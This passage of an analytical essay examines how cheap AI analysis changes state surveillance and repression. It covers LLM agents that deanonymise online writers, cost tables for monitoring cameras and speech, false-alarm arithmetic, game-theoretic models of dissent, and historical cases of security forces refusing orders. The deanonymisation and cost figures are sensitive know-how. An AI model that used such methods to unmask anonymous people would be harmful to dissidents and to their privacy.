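The researchers acknowledge that these people, who had once linked their accounts to their real names, had probably been less careful than a dissident would be. They also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists whose names Anthropic had withheld. By the researchers' own judgment, it identified nine and got two wrong. People who write more are much easier to identify. Asked to match two sets of film comments by the same Reddit user, the system found 3 percent of users who mentioned only one film in both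 sets, but 48 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

People are harder to find among more candidates, but the effect is smaller than one might expect. With nine in ten guesses correct, the share of people found fell from 68 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55 percent among 89,000. Extending the trend, Lermen and colleagues project 27 percent among 100 million, but that group is more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

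Writing style can also identify people. According to a commenter on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably recognise her as the author of unpublished text. Piper has published a great deal, which makes her easier to recognise. Another commenter suggested having a model paraphrase one's writing. That might hide the style, but Lermen's system relies mainly on what people say about themselves, and a faithful paraphrase would keep details such as their city, employer and hobby.

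### The price of interpretation

Until recently, a police officer looking for a woman with a blue banner had to choose a camera and watch the footage. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) describes systems that let people ask questions about video in ordinary language. Schneier says that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible, and that AI does the same for mass spying. A phone company's records, for instance, show who called whom, while spying also reveals what they talked about.

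Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union collected some early prices in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025). The technologist Simon Willison calculated that Google's Gemini model could analyse his 68,000 personal photos for $1.68. Stanley wrote that analysing video appeared to cost about 10 cents per hour. A guard who earns $20 an hour and watches ten screens costs $2 per camera per hour, twenty times as much.

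More detailed analysis can still be expensive. In the March 2026 forum thread *Gemini can now natively embed video, so I built sub-second video search*, a developer who had built a video search tool said that making footage searchable cost $2.50 per hour, which he considered too expensive for continuous use. Another participant calculated that it would cost $14.22 per hour if the tool processed five images per second at the listed price.

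The next table applies these prices to all 70 million American cameras, running day and night for a year. Each still image costs about 0.0025 cents ($1.68 divided by 68,000), and one image every ten seconds adds up to 3.15 million per camera.

| Method | Per camera per year | All 70 million cameras |
|---|---|---|
| One still image every ten seconds | $78 | $5.5 billion |
| Video at 10 cents an hour | $876 | $61 billion |
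| A guard watching ten screens | $17,520 | $1.2 trillion |
| Searchable video at $2.50 an hour | $21,900 | $1.5 trillion |

In a 2026 essay on this question, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumed 100 million cameras, which would raise the lowest figure to about $7.8 billion. The totals exclude the cost of transmitting and storing the footage and of getting access to the cameras, most of which are privately owned. They also vary by a factor of almost 300 depending on how closely the AI examines the footage. One image every ten seconds may show that a person was in the square but miss them handing somebody a leaflet.

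However, a government seldom needs to watch every camera in the country. At 10 cents per hour of video, analysing six hours from each of 500 cameras around a protest would cost $300.

AI can also process speech and text cheaply. In 2023, OpenAI began selling access to its Whisper model, charging 0.6 cents per minute to transcribe speech or translate it into English. At that price, continuously transcribing 4,000 telephone lines, the most the Stasi could tap, would cost about $12.6 million a year. For letters, suppose a language model costs $1 per million tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. A Stasi reader's daily quota of 800 letters, at 300 words each, comes to about 320,000 tokens, which would cost 32 cents to process. Translating and summarising the letters might cost a few times more, but still less than an hour of the reader's wages.

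### When expense protected people

Police could legally watch people in the street, but most people were protected because nobody would pay to have them watched. Stanley asks readers to imagine police officers and guards on every block and in every shop around the clock, noting what people wear and whom they are with. No city would pay for that many officers, but a city might pay for cameras and software that do much the same work.

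*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* applies this to searches of records. Searching the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder is a waste of money if an investigator has to do it, but if a language model can search records for pennies, it may make sense to search a hundred times as many as an investigator would. The essay argues that ideas about which searches are reasonable developed when searching was expensive, so they may permit far more than anyone expected once it becomes cheap.

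Lermen and colleagues use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that anonymous writers used to have. Their system relies on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so its main effect is to make identifying people cheaper. At $1 to $4 per account, trying to identify the owners of 10 million accounts would cost $10 million to $40 million. If investigators needed three hours per account at $50 an hour, the same work would cost $1.5 billion and occupy nearly 17,000 people for a year.

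The high cost of surveillance protected people who had not yet attracted the state's attention, whom a government has to find if it wants to stop opposition before it organises. It never protected people the state already wanted to watch. Some of the Stasi's files on individuals, for example, run to more than a hundred volumes. The protection was a side effect of cost rather than a legal right, so someone who loses it may have no grounds to go to court.

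Cheap identity checks can sometimes help innocent people. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* suggests that with a national face database, US immigration officers would have no excuse for holding a legal resident when they could check the database and release the person at once. This would only work if the database were right and the officers accepted the result.

### False alarms and cheap follow-up

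Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10 million are organising protests, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of organisers and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 of the organisers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 people, or about 100,000, so about one flagged person in a hundred is an organiser. A police force that arrested everyone flagged would mostly be arresting people who had done nothing to oppose the government.

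The result changes if the police can run a second test on everyone flagged, as long as its errors are independent of the first test's.

| Independent checks | Organisers still flagged | Others still flagged | Organisers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two | 980 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| Three | 970 | 10 | 99% |

The cost of follow-up therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the original test. If an officer costs $300 a day and needs a day to look into each person, checking the 101,000 people flagged by the test would cost $30 million and occupy about 460 officers for a year. An AI system that did it for $2 each would cost about $200,000. The table comparing ways to match LinkedIn and Hacker News profiles shows a real improvement of this kind. With 99 percent of guesses right, adding a comparison by reasoning models increased the share of people found from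 4.4 to 45.1 percent.

Making the tests independent is hard in practice. A street vendor who works in the protest square every day will look suspicious in both phone location data and camera footage. Suppose that every further test also wrongly flags a fifth of the people wrongly flagged at first, like this vendor. After two checks, about 20,800 innocent people remain instead of 1,000, and fewer than one flagged person in twenty is an organiser. A third check still leaves about 20,000. To clear the vendor, somebody has to look at a different kind of evidence, such as a trading licence.

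Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only on the most certain cases. Lermen and colleagues considered a case where only one in 10,000 of the people an attacker looks for has a matching account, the same proportion as the organisers. They estimate that their system would still find at least 9 percent of those matches, with nine in ten of its guesses correct. If the same rates applied to the organisers, the system would catch 90 of them and wrongly accuse ten other people.

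This estimate depends on an error rate too low for the researchers' test to confirm. To wrongly flag only ten of almost 10 million innocent people, the system could make no more than about one mistake per million, but the researchers tested it on just 5,000 accounts without a match. If it made one mistake per 10,000, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the 90 organisers.

How much false alarms restrain a government depends on what it does with the list. A court that requires good evidence against each person should reject a list that is 99 percent wrong. A ruler who only wants to keep likely troublemakers off the trains for a weekend may find it good enough, especially if stopping 101,000 people causes him little trouble. Complete records also help officials who have already chosen their target. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives the example of a road where everyone drives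 20 miles an hour over the limit. If cameras record every car, the police can fine any driver they choose, including one who has criticised them.

### Systems in China, the United States and India

China has combined all four stages on a large scale. It has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, or nearly one for every two people, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). One man, Lao Duan, who had lost his job and could not repay his loans, was on a government blacklist when he visited Beijing. Cameras at a major intersection recognised his face, and a large electronic billboard nearby displayed it with his name, citizen ID number and a message that he was untrustworthy. Interpretation was simple here because the system only had to look him up on a list. Schneier on Security adds that China is linking such systems to its monitoring and censorship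 of the internet.

One correct match doesn't show how often the cameras are wrong. In 2018 a system in the city of Ningbo publicly identified Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large appliance company, as a jaywalker. The camera had captured her face from an advertisement on the side of a bus.

In the United States, companies and local police forces own much of the surveillance equipment, and a federal agency can gain a great deal from access to it. Flock Safety began with cameras that read number plates. Its network now also includes gunshot detectors and drones that it can send to an incident, according to the investment firm a16z. WBUR (2026) reported that a leak from Flock's cameras showed details down to pedestrians' outfits.

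Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance*, use an invented protester called Maria, who has no criminal record, to illustrate what such a network could do. As Maria drives to a demonstration in Chicago, a plate reader recognises the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper sticker and sends an automatic alert. Unlike a plate reader that only checks for cars on a list of stolen vehicles, one that searches for slogans can pick out people nobody had thought to list.

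Maria is fictional, but Cohn and Schneier write in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance is Enough* (2026) that the immigration agency ICE already uses mass surveillance in immigration cases and against people exercising their free speech rights. They cite ICE's handheld face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, and police searches of Flock's network for protesters and activists.

Some American systems work badly even at simpler tasks. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison’s AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* describes AI weapon detectors in schools that flagged notebooks as weapons and missed real ones. One school administrator said the confusion had produced "the least safe day". Checking a bag takes a minute, so most false alarms are quick to correct, but checking flagged bags won't find the weapons that the detector missed.

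The police count of 2,873 people matched at the Delhi protests does not show how many of the matches were wrong. In 2022 Delhi police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treated a similarity score above 80 percent as a positive match. The score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. If one innocent person in a thousand scored above 80 percent against someone in the database, a crowd of 30,000 students would produce about 30 false matches each time it passed the cameras.

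## Whether better monitoring prevents resistance

Cheaper surveillance need not lead to fewer protests, because digital technology helps people organise and also helps the police watch them. The outcome depends on how each side responds to the other. In Delhi, an online meme had helped to bring tens of thousands of students to Jantar Mantar before police scanned their faces there.

### A contest in which both sides get better tools

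Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model repression and dissent as a game between an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, such as tracking organisers and censoring their messages. This stops the group from organising with probability *S*(*r*). The opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into dissent, such as strikes and protests. If prevention fails, this effort topples the government with probability *G*(*p*).

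The government therefore falls with probability [1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*). If prevention works 60 percent of the time and an organised opposition would win half the time, the government's chance of falling is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent.

Staying in power is worth 1 to the government, and its fall is worth 1 to the opposition. Each side also pays for its own effort, and a higher level of technology, *t*, makes effort cheaper for both. Each adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. These are the first-order conditions:

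- Government: *S*′(*r*) × *G*(*p*) = the cost of one more unit of repression
- Opposition: *G*′(*p*) × [1 − *S*(*r*)] = the cost of one more unit of organising

*S*′(*r*) is how much one more unit of repression adds to the chance of prevention, and *G*′(*p*) is how much one more unit of organising adds to the chance of victory.

The government gains from stopping an opposition only if that opposition would have won. Stopping a group with a 50 percent chance of winning is worth ten times as much as stopping one with a 5 percent chance. So the government represses more when it expects more effort from the opposition. The opposition's effort is wasted whenever the government stops it. If the government succeeds 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, the same organising is worth only a quarter as much to the opposition, so it does less of it.

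Better technology gives the government two reasons to repress more, because repression becomes easier and the opposition is better equipped. The opposition can organise more easily, but its efforts are also more likely to fail. Dragu and Lupu prove that in their model preventive repression always rises with technology, while the opposition's effort can rise or fall.

### A worked illustration

Dragu and Lupu illustrate the model with simple formulas, in which *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and the terms *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t* reduce the two sides' payoffs. The first-order conditions are then *r* = *tp* and *p* = *t*(1 − *r*), which give *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²). The table gives these values for four levels of technology. The numbers do not describe any real country.

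| Technology, *t* | Government prevents organising | Opposition wins if it organises | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 19% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

Technology helps the opposition at first. At low levels of technology, the government hardly represses because the opposition is too weak to justify the expense. As technology improves, the risk to the government rises until *t* reaches about 0.58, then falls as prevention begins to stop most groups before they can act.

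An opposition that manages to organise has a 40 percent chance of winning at both *t* = 0.5 and *t* = 2, but the government is four times as likely to fall at *t* = 0.5 because more opposition movements get started. A researcher who studied only organised movements would miss this difference.

The government does not necessarily gain from the technology, even if its hold on power becomes safer. At *t* = 2, it spends 0.16 on repression, and the value of power, after allowing for that spending and the risk of losing power, is 0.76. At *t* = 0.2, the risk is higher, but the government spends almost nothing on repression, so the value is 0.81. A ruler with little technology might therefore prefer to keep more of it out.

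The ruler would do better still to allow only the tools that help him. If organising stays as difficult as it is at *t* = 1, easier prevention reduces the chance of overthrow from 44 percent at *t* = 0.5 to 11 percent at *t* = 2. Dragu and Lupu think China comes close to this. Its government lets people use the internet, and even complain about some policies, but censors posts that could lead to collective action.

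They also suggest reading the model in reverse, so that legal limits that make preventive repression harder would reduce repression and increase dissent. In the illustration, a court that pushed the government back from *t* = 2 to *t* = 0.5 would quadruple the government's risk of falling, which gives an authoritarian government a strong reason to ignore the court.

Helping only the opposition has a limited effect because the government responds. If prevention stays as difficult as it is at *t* = 1, making organising easier raises the chance of overthrow from 14 percent at *t* = 0.2 to 25 percent at *t* = 1, but the chance falls to 22 percent at *t* = 2.

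### The assumptions that matter

Dragu and Lupu show in an appendix that their results hold if one side acts first and the other sees its choice imperfectly. Other assumptions matter more. The model represents the opposition as a single player, so it leaves out cascades in which each protester waits to see how many others have joined. The illustration also assumes that technology lowers both sides' costs equally. Because *t* has no unit, nobody can tell whether a real country is above or below 0.58.

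In the model, repression also never creates opponents. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* suggests that tools of control may produce the discontent they are meant to suppress. If arresting one organiser turned three of their cousins against the government, more repression could make the government less safe.

The state's late advantage also depends on prevention becoming almost certain as technology improves. If bad data and evasion kept prevention from ever working more than half the time, the government's chance of falling at *t* = 1 would still be 25 percent. But at *t* = 2 it would be 50 percent instead of 8, because the government could prevent only half of attempts, while the opposition could organise so easily that it would win whenever it got started. The long-run prediction therefore depends on whether surveillance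 has such a ceiling, which cannot be determined from the model.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China is the best place to look for evidence because its local governments bought surveillance systems at different times. But police tend to buy more equipment where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison between cities could make the equipment look like a cause of it.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather to get around this. They combined 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, covering demands and threats as well as protests, with records of police purchases since 2013. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, some kinds of weather make it more likely that a city will have unrest too. They asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in cities where the police already had more facial recognition.

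The effect of the weather was a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology, which is roughly the typical gap between a city and the average. A similar increase in police purchases of AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result is not simply due to some cities being richer or better run.

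The estimate is imprecise, and in the basic version its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Although the weather was random, police forces chose whether to buy AI, so something else about the forces that bought it could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

They also found that unrest led police to buy more facial recognition in the following quarter. Forces that did so later hired fewer officers, with a larger share in desk jobs. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. At least in this industry, this is the opposite of the usual expectation that repression holds back innovation.

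These results date from before police could use language models to search video or summarise messages. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented at a conference in August 2026, located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their positions with 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density by itself made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protests within 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a few hundred metres further away.

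Both studies suggest that identifying people matters more than filming them. A protester can walk away from a camera, but police who use facial recognition to identify an organiser can visit them at home before the next march. However, the newer finding is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also police protests differently.

### Arrests instead of welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a ruler who knows more about people's complaints is more likely to arrest opponents than to fix the complaints. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely unhappy has to spend money on everyone to keep the unhappy from protesting. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

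Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures, each made up of several counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups' counties between 1994 and 2007. Counties that got the system early increased public security spending by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than the others, depending on the method. Xu estimated that they spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security, and about 31 million less on welfare, than they would have without the early rollout.

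The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Using a list of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, Xu found about 0.1 more detentions a year in each pilot county. The average was 0.13, so detentions almost doubled. The gap had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most active dissidents or because the others had learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which.

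The evidence on welfare is less convincing for the second phase. The number of hospital beds grew more slowly in pilot counties, but the numbers of welfare centres and pupils did not clearly change. Xu also counts smaller harvests as a decline in public goods, although places that install street cameras may simply be losing farmland to towns.

None of this measures protest directly, but it affects the earlier argument about why states accept checks. Rulers often gave people benefits because they could not find and arrest everyone who might cause trouble. If Xu is right, surveillance gives rulers less reason to provide those benefits long before machines replace anyone's work.

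### The people who act on the information

Cameras can identify angry residents but cannot talk them out of protesting. In China, people in red armbands do much of that work. They patrol neighbourhoods, visit residents the state considers a risk, and try to settle disputes. For *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) interviewed some of them in Shaanxi province. Many neighbourhoods score them out of ten each month and cut their pay when they lose points. They lose one point for missing a visit and two to five for letting a complaint grow into collective action.

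Guo found fewer protests where there was more surveillance, whether human or digital. But only human agents, not cameras, made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. Agents can offer one family help with a housing problem and warn another about what happens to people who march. A government that relied on cameras alone would lose this ability to bargain and threaten.

These agents have reasons to avoid work, since knocking on an angry person's door is unpleasant and filing a false report is easy. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on how Chinese cities also monitor the agents. Neighbourhood workers carry phones that track their location and must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Zhang and his team used 51,611 government contracts and found that protests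 declined in cities that adopted such systems.

Monitoring a few thousand employees is much cheaper than monitoring millions of residents, and the public objects to it less. Monitoring employees also removes one of the quieter ways they can individually veto a policy, which is to do the job badly. But a worker's phone can show only that the worker stood outside a door, not whether the report about the people inside was true.

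### Evidence from other countries

China's local governments operate under one ruling party, so their experience may not carry over to other countries. Dragu and Lupu note that wider internet access was associated with more democracy in early comparisons between countries. That would fit the left-hand side of their curve, where technology mainly helps people organise. But countries also tend to get richer as they go online, which may explain some of the association, and researchers have not agreed on the internet's effect.

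*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 sales, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Established democracies did not show this pattern.

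The timing suggests that governments buy the technology in response to unrest, much as Chinese police do. It doesn't show that the purchases worked or that they caused the institutions to decline. A government that has decided to crush its opposition may close newspapers and replace judges in the same year it buys cameras, and would have done so without the cameras.

### Fear, habit and approval

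Surveillance can also deter people without an arrest, through a chilling effect, in which people avoid something lawful because they fear what could follow. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Reading the articles was legal, and there was little sign that anyone would be punished for it.

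Not opening a web page is a small sacrifice, so we can infer little from the result about people who are angry enough to march. The effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and learn what happens to those who disobey. A government could try to renew the fear with more arrests, but it would lose some of the advantage of a system that works without arrests.

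Many people in China approve of surveillance. Guo showed some survey respondents a government message about how cameras help care for children and the elderly, and their support for expanding surveillance rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. About 46 percent of respondents had no interest in joining petitions or protests, and many did not feel that surveillance put them personally at risk. They may be right about the risk, but in Weingast's game they are the group that has no complaint against the ruler yet. The survey also had few respondents from ethnic minority regions such as Xinjiang, where people have more to fear.

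High approval in a survey is hard to interpret where criticism is dangerous, because some respondents may have given the answer they thought safest. Rulers face the same problem, known as the dictator's dilemma, when they try to gauge their own support.

### Bad data and people who adapt

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that there is a limit to how well surveillance can work. Any system that scores people for political risk needs a cut-off. If it is low, officials harass many harmless people and create new grievances, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system mostly flags harmless people. The paper concludes that no amount of computing power can change this.

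That claim is too strong, because cheap follow-up checks can clear most of these people if they make different mistakes from the first check. The argument is stronger where every check relies on the same bad information, since a second algorithm cannot correct a false report if it was trained on that report. Chinese officials lose promotions over unrest, so some have reason to hide it. When Beijing calls for vigilance, they have reason to exaggerate threats instead. Companies that sell surveillance systems also overstate how well they work.

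Officials can also misuse a system that works as designed. During the pandemic, China gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, people in Henan province tried to travel to protest after rural banks froze their savings. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red. This probably kept some of them at home, so in the short term it worked as preventive repression. But it also showed people who heard about it that a red code might have nothing to do with health.

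People who know what a surveillance system detects can avoid detection by inventing new slang, leaving their phones at home or talking in person. Officials then have to retrain the system, because it learned from the old behaviour, and people change their behaviour again. This takes effort on both sides. It can also hurt a protest movement, because a code word that the police can't understand may confuse the strangers whom the organisers hoped to recruit.

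Under censorship, a model trained on what people dare to write will also tend to overestimate how contented they are. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made this argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) and warned that autocrats could come to trust AI systems that repeat the regime's own errors. In a democracy, a critical newspaper or a lost election is more likely to expose such errors.

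A state can partly escape this problem by relying on what people do instead of what they say, because people can praise the government online more easily than they can hide every journey and payment. But data on journeys and payments is better evidence that two people met than of how many others would join them in a march. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but they doubt that it can pick out future dissidents among millions of people with no record.

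If that distinction holds, surveillance should work best against movements that depend on known leaders and less well against sudden anger shared by people who have never protested before. The Chinese studies are consistent with this, since a system that makes ordinary local unrest less likely could still leave the government exposed to a rare, very large protest.

### Protests under surveillance

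Large protests have broken out under extensive surveillance. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest the government's pandemic restrictions. The sheets gave censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. The protests may have hastened the decision, but the restrictions were also damaging the economy and exhausting local officials. The authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters, so surveillance could still be used against individuals after it had failed to stop the protests.

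Protesters elsewhere have faced the same danger, and avoiding arrest at a march no longer means they are safe. According to the Journal of Democracy, protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 wore masks, carried umbrellas and pointed lasers at cameras, but police reportedly used AI to identify and arrest some of them. In Moscow, also according to the journal, the city's facial recognition network reportedly helped police track and detain demonstrators in 2021. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites Amnesty International's finding that the Kenyan authorities used technology to monitor and target protesters in 2024 and 2025.

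After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran's government responded by installing AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Women continued to defy the code in public. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, including the use of live ammunition and foreign militias, and say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

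In Dragu and Lupu's terms, prevention failed in Iran and the opposition still lost. The cameras did not stop the uprising, but they were for enforcing a dress code, so they are a poor test of a system built to find organisers. The government also had enough armed men willing to shoot. If those men had refused, people might now cite Iran, with the same cameras, as proof that surveillance cannot save a regime.

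Nepal's government fell in September 2025, days after it blocked 26 social media platforms. The block angered young people who were already using the platforms to complain about corruption and the privileges of politicians' children. Police killed at least 19 people during protests on 8 September, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. This is weak evidence about surveillance, because blocking a platform also cuts off messages that the police could have read. But it suggests that a government can harm itself by trying to take away the opposition's tools, while Dragu and Lupu's model assumes that this has no downside for the government.

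The governments of Iran and Nepal differed in their armed forces, their institutions and how far they were prepared to go to suppress protest, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of technology. All these protests are also a misleading sample, because they are the ones that governments failed to prevent. News reports and databases of unrest seldom include a meeting that never took place because the police visited its organiser the night before.

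The same problem affects figures on state violence. Dragu and Lupu point out that killings and other violent abuses could decline because governments have become better at stopping people from organising, even if their respect for human rights has not improved. If police in a country shoot no protesters, that could mean people are free to protest or that the government prevents protests from forming.

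## Soldiers and officials who refuse, and machines that could replace them

Iran's government survived the uprising of January 2026 largely because enough armed men were willing to follow orders to shoot. Under other governments, police or soldiers given similar orders have stayed home, stalled, or refused outright. Each of them held a veto, but it usually mattered only when many used it at once. A government with capable AI could give some of their work to machines, which are unlikely to refuse an order unless someone designs them to.

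### Why the people who carry out repression can refuse

A ruler who wants to clear a square needs people to drive trucks, hold the line, make arrests and guard prisoners, and he can't watch all of them. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one person depends on another whose interests differ and whose effort is hard to see. Scott Tyson's *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018) builds a theory of repression around it. In a related model, *Repressive agent defections*, a leader who fears desertion has a reason to repress more, because repression makes him look less likely to fall.

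Soldiers and officials care whether the government will survive because they have to live under whoever wins. Suppose an officer who fires on a crowd goes unpunished if the government survives but faces trial if it falls, a penalty of 10. If he refuses, he faces a court martial if the government survives, a penalty of 20, and goes unpunished if it falls. He does better to refuse only if he puts the government's chance of survival below one in three. Now suppose he finds shooting unarmed people so repugnant that doing it is as bad for him as a further penalty of 10. He will then refuse whenever he puts that chance below two in three.

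When officers learn that others have refused orders, they also become less confident that the government will prevail, so refusals can spread through an army much as protest spreads through a crowd.

Agents can also fail a ruler without refusing orders, by pocketing the money he gives them. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) models a ruler with wealth *W* who gives his security service a budget *B*. The service spends *S* on security and keeps the rest. If the regime falls, the service loses a fraction *γ* of what it kept, and the remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank. In the simplest case, where *W* is 1 and the chance of survival equals *S*, the service maximizes the amount it expects to keep, (*B* − *S*)(1 − *γ* + *γS*). It therefore chooses *S* = (*B* − *k*)/2, where *k* = (1 − *γ*)/*γ*, so a budget below *k* buys no security. The ruler maximizes the expected value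 of his remaining wealth by setting *B* = (1 + *k*)/2.

The table works this out for a ruler with wealth of 100.

| Share of its takings the service loses if the regime falls | Budget | Spent on security | Chance the regime survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| 80% | 62.5 | 18.8 | 19% |
| 60% | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8% |

When the security service's fortunes depend less on the ruler's, he spends more on the service and gets less security in return. Dragu and Gieczewski conclude that a large security budget can be a sign of weakness, citing the Russian army's poor performance in Ukraine in 2022 as an example. If the service stole nothing, the ruler would still choose a budget of 50, but all of it would go on security and his chance of survival would be 50 percent. Machines could therefore help a ruler even if his human agents would never have mutinied, provided the companies supplying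 the machines don't take the money instead.

*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models security agents who use political influence to take a share of the ruler's gains. In the model, the ruler is less likely to survive if the agents can also enrich themselves in ways that don't directly hurt him, because these opportunities for corruption distort their incentives to stop his opponents.

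### Leipzig, October 1989

In the week before they held back, Leipzig's police twice obeyed orders to use force. On 2 October, police with helmets, shields, batons and dogs confronted a march of up to 20,000 people, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*, published by a museum in the Stasi's former district headquarters. Five days later, on East Germany's fortieth anniversary, they broke up a smaller crowd and injured many people. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 7, 1989* adds that they used a water cannon for the first time that day.

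The next march was due on Monday 9 October. The day before, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, telegraphed regional party chiefs to stop any further disturbances from the outset. Erich Mielke, the Stasi minister, told his staff to carry their weapons at all times and to keep reserves ready to break up gatherings. According to Hertle's tenth-anniversary newspaper article, *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi men and factory militia. They were to prevent a march from forming and, if that failed, to split it, surround the groups and arrest the leaders.

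The police had expected up to 50,000 people, and more than 70,000 came. At 6.35 p.m. the district police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's agreement that the police should protect themselves instead of attacking. The head of the district's emergency command, Helmut Hackenberg, then ordered them to take no action unless demonstrators attacked. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station. By the time Krenz rang back, the march had passed the station.

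These men asked for a different order or waited until the old one became impossible to carry out, but none openly defied Honecker. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* likewise reports that the police chief suggested a retreat, and *9 October in Leipzig* says the forces had no orders from Berlin to intervene and withdrew.

Refusals were clearer among the lower ranks. Only one battalion of the factory militia turned up at full strength. Five other militia units had between 40 and 58 percent of their men, and the missing men had stayed at home or changed sides. Dragu and Gieczewski cite an account in which local Stasi offices also ignored an order from Mielke on 8 October to begin mass arrests. Hertle describes that day's orders in some detail but mentions no such refusal, so this claim is less certain than the militia's attendance figures.

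Hertle thinks the size of the crowd broke the will to act. The interior ministry's chief of staff, watching live pictures in Berlin, concluded that there was no way to push so many people off the ring road. Machines might also have been unable to clear it, unless someone had allowed them to shoot. But they would have been there, and they could have started carrying out the plan approved three days earlier without anyone having to look at the crowd and decide again.

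### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group that included the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, tried to depose President Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the opposition from the republic's parliament building, known as the White House. By the night of 20 August about 100,000 civilians had gathered around it.

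The KGB's Alpha unit was to lead the assault. Its members thought they could take the building in 15 to 30 minutes but feared killing more people than had died in Tiananmen Square two years earlier, and they told their commander they would not take part. Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021), by the journalist David Satter, gives a further reason. In January the unit had helped attack the television tower in Vilnius, where 14 Lithuanians and one Alpha member died. The KGB then concealed the unit's role, and no senior official went to the dead man's funeral. The members felt their superiors had disowned them, and they did not want to take the blame for a second massacre.

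Yazov could still have used the army. Shortly after midnight, three civilians died in a clash with troops elsewhere in the city, and his aides warned him of a "sea of blood". He withdrew the army, the interior ministry's troops also declined to take part, and Kryuchkov cancelled the operation.

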